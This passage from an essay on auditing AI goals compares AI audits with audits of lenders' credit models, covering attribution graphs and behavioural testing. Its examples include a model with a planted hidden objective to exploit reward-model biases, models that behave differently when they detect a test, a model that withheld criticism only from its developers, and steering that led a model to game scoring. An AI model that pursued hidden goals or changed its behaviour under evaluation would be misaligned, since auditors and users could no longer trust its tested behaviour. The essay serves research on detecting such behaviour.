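The second premise is true of SHAP. Bilodeau's theorem showed that SHAP may not even reveal how the output responds to an input. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, go further by tracing the steps between a language model's input and its output.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to build an attribution graph. They first train a replacement for part of the model, made up of millions of features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then remove the minor connections and draw the rest as a graph.

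In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" was not in the prompt, so a method that attributes the answer only to parts of the prompt could not have listed it.

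They also examined the model from the 2025 auditing game, whose hidden objective was to exploit biases in reward models. One feature that represented those biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One of the biases was adding a second verse about the poem the model had just written, which the model often did. Suppressing this feature and others like it cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

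Nobody had trained the model to add those verses. Its developers had trained it to exploit some of the biases and held others back from that training, but it exploited both kinds, along with new ones they described in the prompt. The substitution test is meant to detect this sort of adaptation, which is good evidence of a general objective.

In another example, the model was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and answered "chocolate", a bias its developers had trained directly. The graph showed a weak path through the features for reward-model biases and stronger paths from ordinary features about recipes, so training had apparently created a fixed habit of recommending chocolate alongside the general objective. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables" even though the path through them was weak. An attribution to the words of the prompt could have credited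 "soup" and "ingredient" without distinguishing the habit from the objective.

Attribution graphs can therefore give some evidence of what an output was for, so the second premise is too strong if it covers them. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### What a clean graph is worth

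An attribution graph shares a weakness with the surrogates that lenders offer, because it describes a replacement model instead of the original. For a small test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts in a set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. But two models can produce the same output through different computations, so they also change features in the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts.

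The corrections have no interpretation. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, the graph for the disguised words consisted almost entirely of corrections, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The original graphs also leave out how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model picking up the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention.

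Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a model may give an answer because a feature was suppressed. This limit matters particularly for hidden goals, because if a model held back a forbidden behaviour during a test, its graph might not show that behaviour at all.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that failing to find a problem would justify only a "very modest update" against the view that a model is dangerous. They also knew the planted objective before they looked for it. When Anthropic researchers found a feature for the biases in a replication of the model, they were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. An audit that relies on these newer methods can therefore still pass a model with a prohibited goal.

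### What auditors of AI systems lack

A regulator can add a column for race to a table of loan decisions and compare the groups. No such column exists for most AI goals. An auditor could label each answer by whether it served the user or the reward model, but would first have to suspect that the two goals had diverged. Without those labels, the outcome test has no direct equivalent.

The lender's model also has a fixed list of inputs, whereas an assistant can receive any text, as well as web pages and the results of its own earlier actions. An average conversation is hard to define, so SHAP would have no obvious baseline.

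There is also no agreed population of conversations on which to test an assistant. Regulators can argue about whether to test a pricing rule on rural or urban applicants, but they know roughly who buys insurance. An assistant's future users may ask for things that nobody has tried. The choice of test conversations can decide the result, as with the AuditBench model that withheld criticism only from Anthropic's researchers.

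A credit model also does not change its behaviour in response to an audit unless its owner built it to, whereas a language model may pick up signs of a test from the prompt and behave differently.

### What they have instead

The other differences make an AI system easier to audit. A developer can test copies of a model in as many invented situations as its budget allows, without waiting for customers. It can also inspect the activations, search the training data and retrain the model without part of that data. In the auditing game, the model with the planted objective learned about reward-model biases from documents, so a search of its training data could have led an auditor to the objective.

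Developers usually have earlier versions of a model too, whereas an auditor of a lender seldom gets the old model, let alone its internal workings. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier OpenAI work that compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked out the features whose activity changed most. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents attribution graphs that show only the difference in computation between a base model and its successor.

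Outside auditors of AI systems may not get them either. If they can only query the system, they can ask a wider range of questions than the lender's auditor but otherwise have little more to work with.

Retraining is also harder with a large language model than with a credit model. A credit model costs little to retrain, so the main obstacle is getting the lender's permission. Repeating a large language model's whole training would be far too expensive for a routine audit, so a developer would probably rerun only the later stages. If early goals persist in language models as they did in the mazes, this partial retraining could leave the source of the problem in place.

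### Whether enough varied tests would do

One could object that auditors don't need to identify goals. If two models behave the same way in every situation, no user is worse off with one than the other. Amin and Singh likewise regard reward functions that lead to the same choices everywhere as different descriptions of the same incentives.

Mathematical results support relying on tests. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose how the environment responds to each action can recover an agent's reward function, apart from its units, in a small (logarithmic) number of experiments, unless the agent values every state equally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for a class of agents whose choices are partly random, observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments helps resolve ambiguity about its reward function.

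Amin and Singh's result requires the agent to choose optimally for the same reward function in every experiment. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers models whose behaviour can depend on signs that they are being tested. It proves that no finite set of behavioural tests can identify such a model's objective. Passing the tests shows only that the model is one of many possible models that comply under those conditions, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. The proof assumes that models can behave this way and that the tests differ from ordinary use in some way the model can detect. It applies whether the model is deceiving the auditor or has merely overfitted to the tests.

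There is some evidence that signs of this kind can matter. The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers pushed a Qwen model's activations towards the idea that a program, not a person, would grade its answers. This substantially changed how the model behaved in several safety tests, including tests for falsehoods and for gaming the scoring. Because the researchers changed the activations artificially, the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

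The objection is right that what ultimately matters is how the model behaves once people rely on it. But an auditor has to predict that behaviour from a limited number of tests, and knowing the model's goal would improve the prediction. Auditors can also use the two-source audit from work on fairwashing, comparing a model's answers in tests with records of its ordinary use.

### Whether goals are too vague to audit

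A sceptic might say that a model has only a large collection of habits, not goals, and that auditors cannot test for something as loosely defined as a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result seems to support this view. If any goal fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, then attributing a goal to a model is uninformative until the auditor also specifies how well the model pursues it.

Once the auditor does so, they can use the claim to make predictions. Brown and Young assumed that each agent had a score for every object and was more likely to choose the object with the higher score. They estimated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Unrelated habits would not have been so predictable. Training had not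 required the agents' choices to be this consistent, since the agents had learned to reach one object at a time.

Language models may be less consistent than maze agents, and the sceptic is partly right about the soup. The model recommended chocolate both from habit and because of its objective, so there is no simple answer to whether it has the goal in that reply. An auditor could still report that suppressing the features for the objective changed the answer, and that the model exploited biases nobody had trained it to exploit. Other auditors can check both findings without agreeing on what a goal is.
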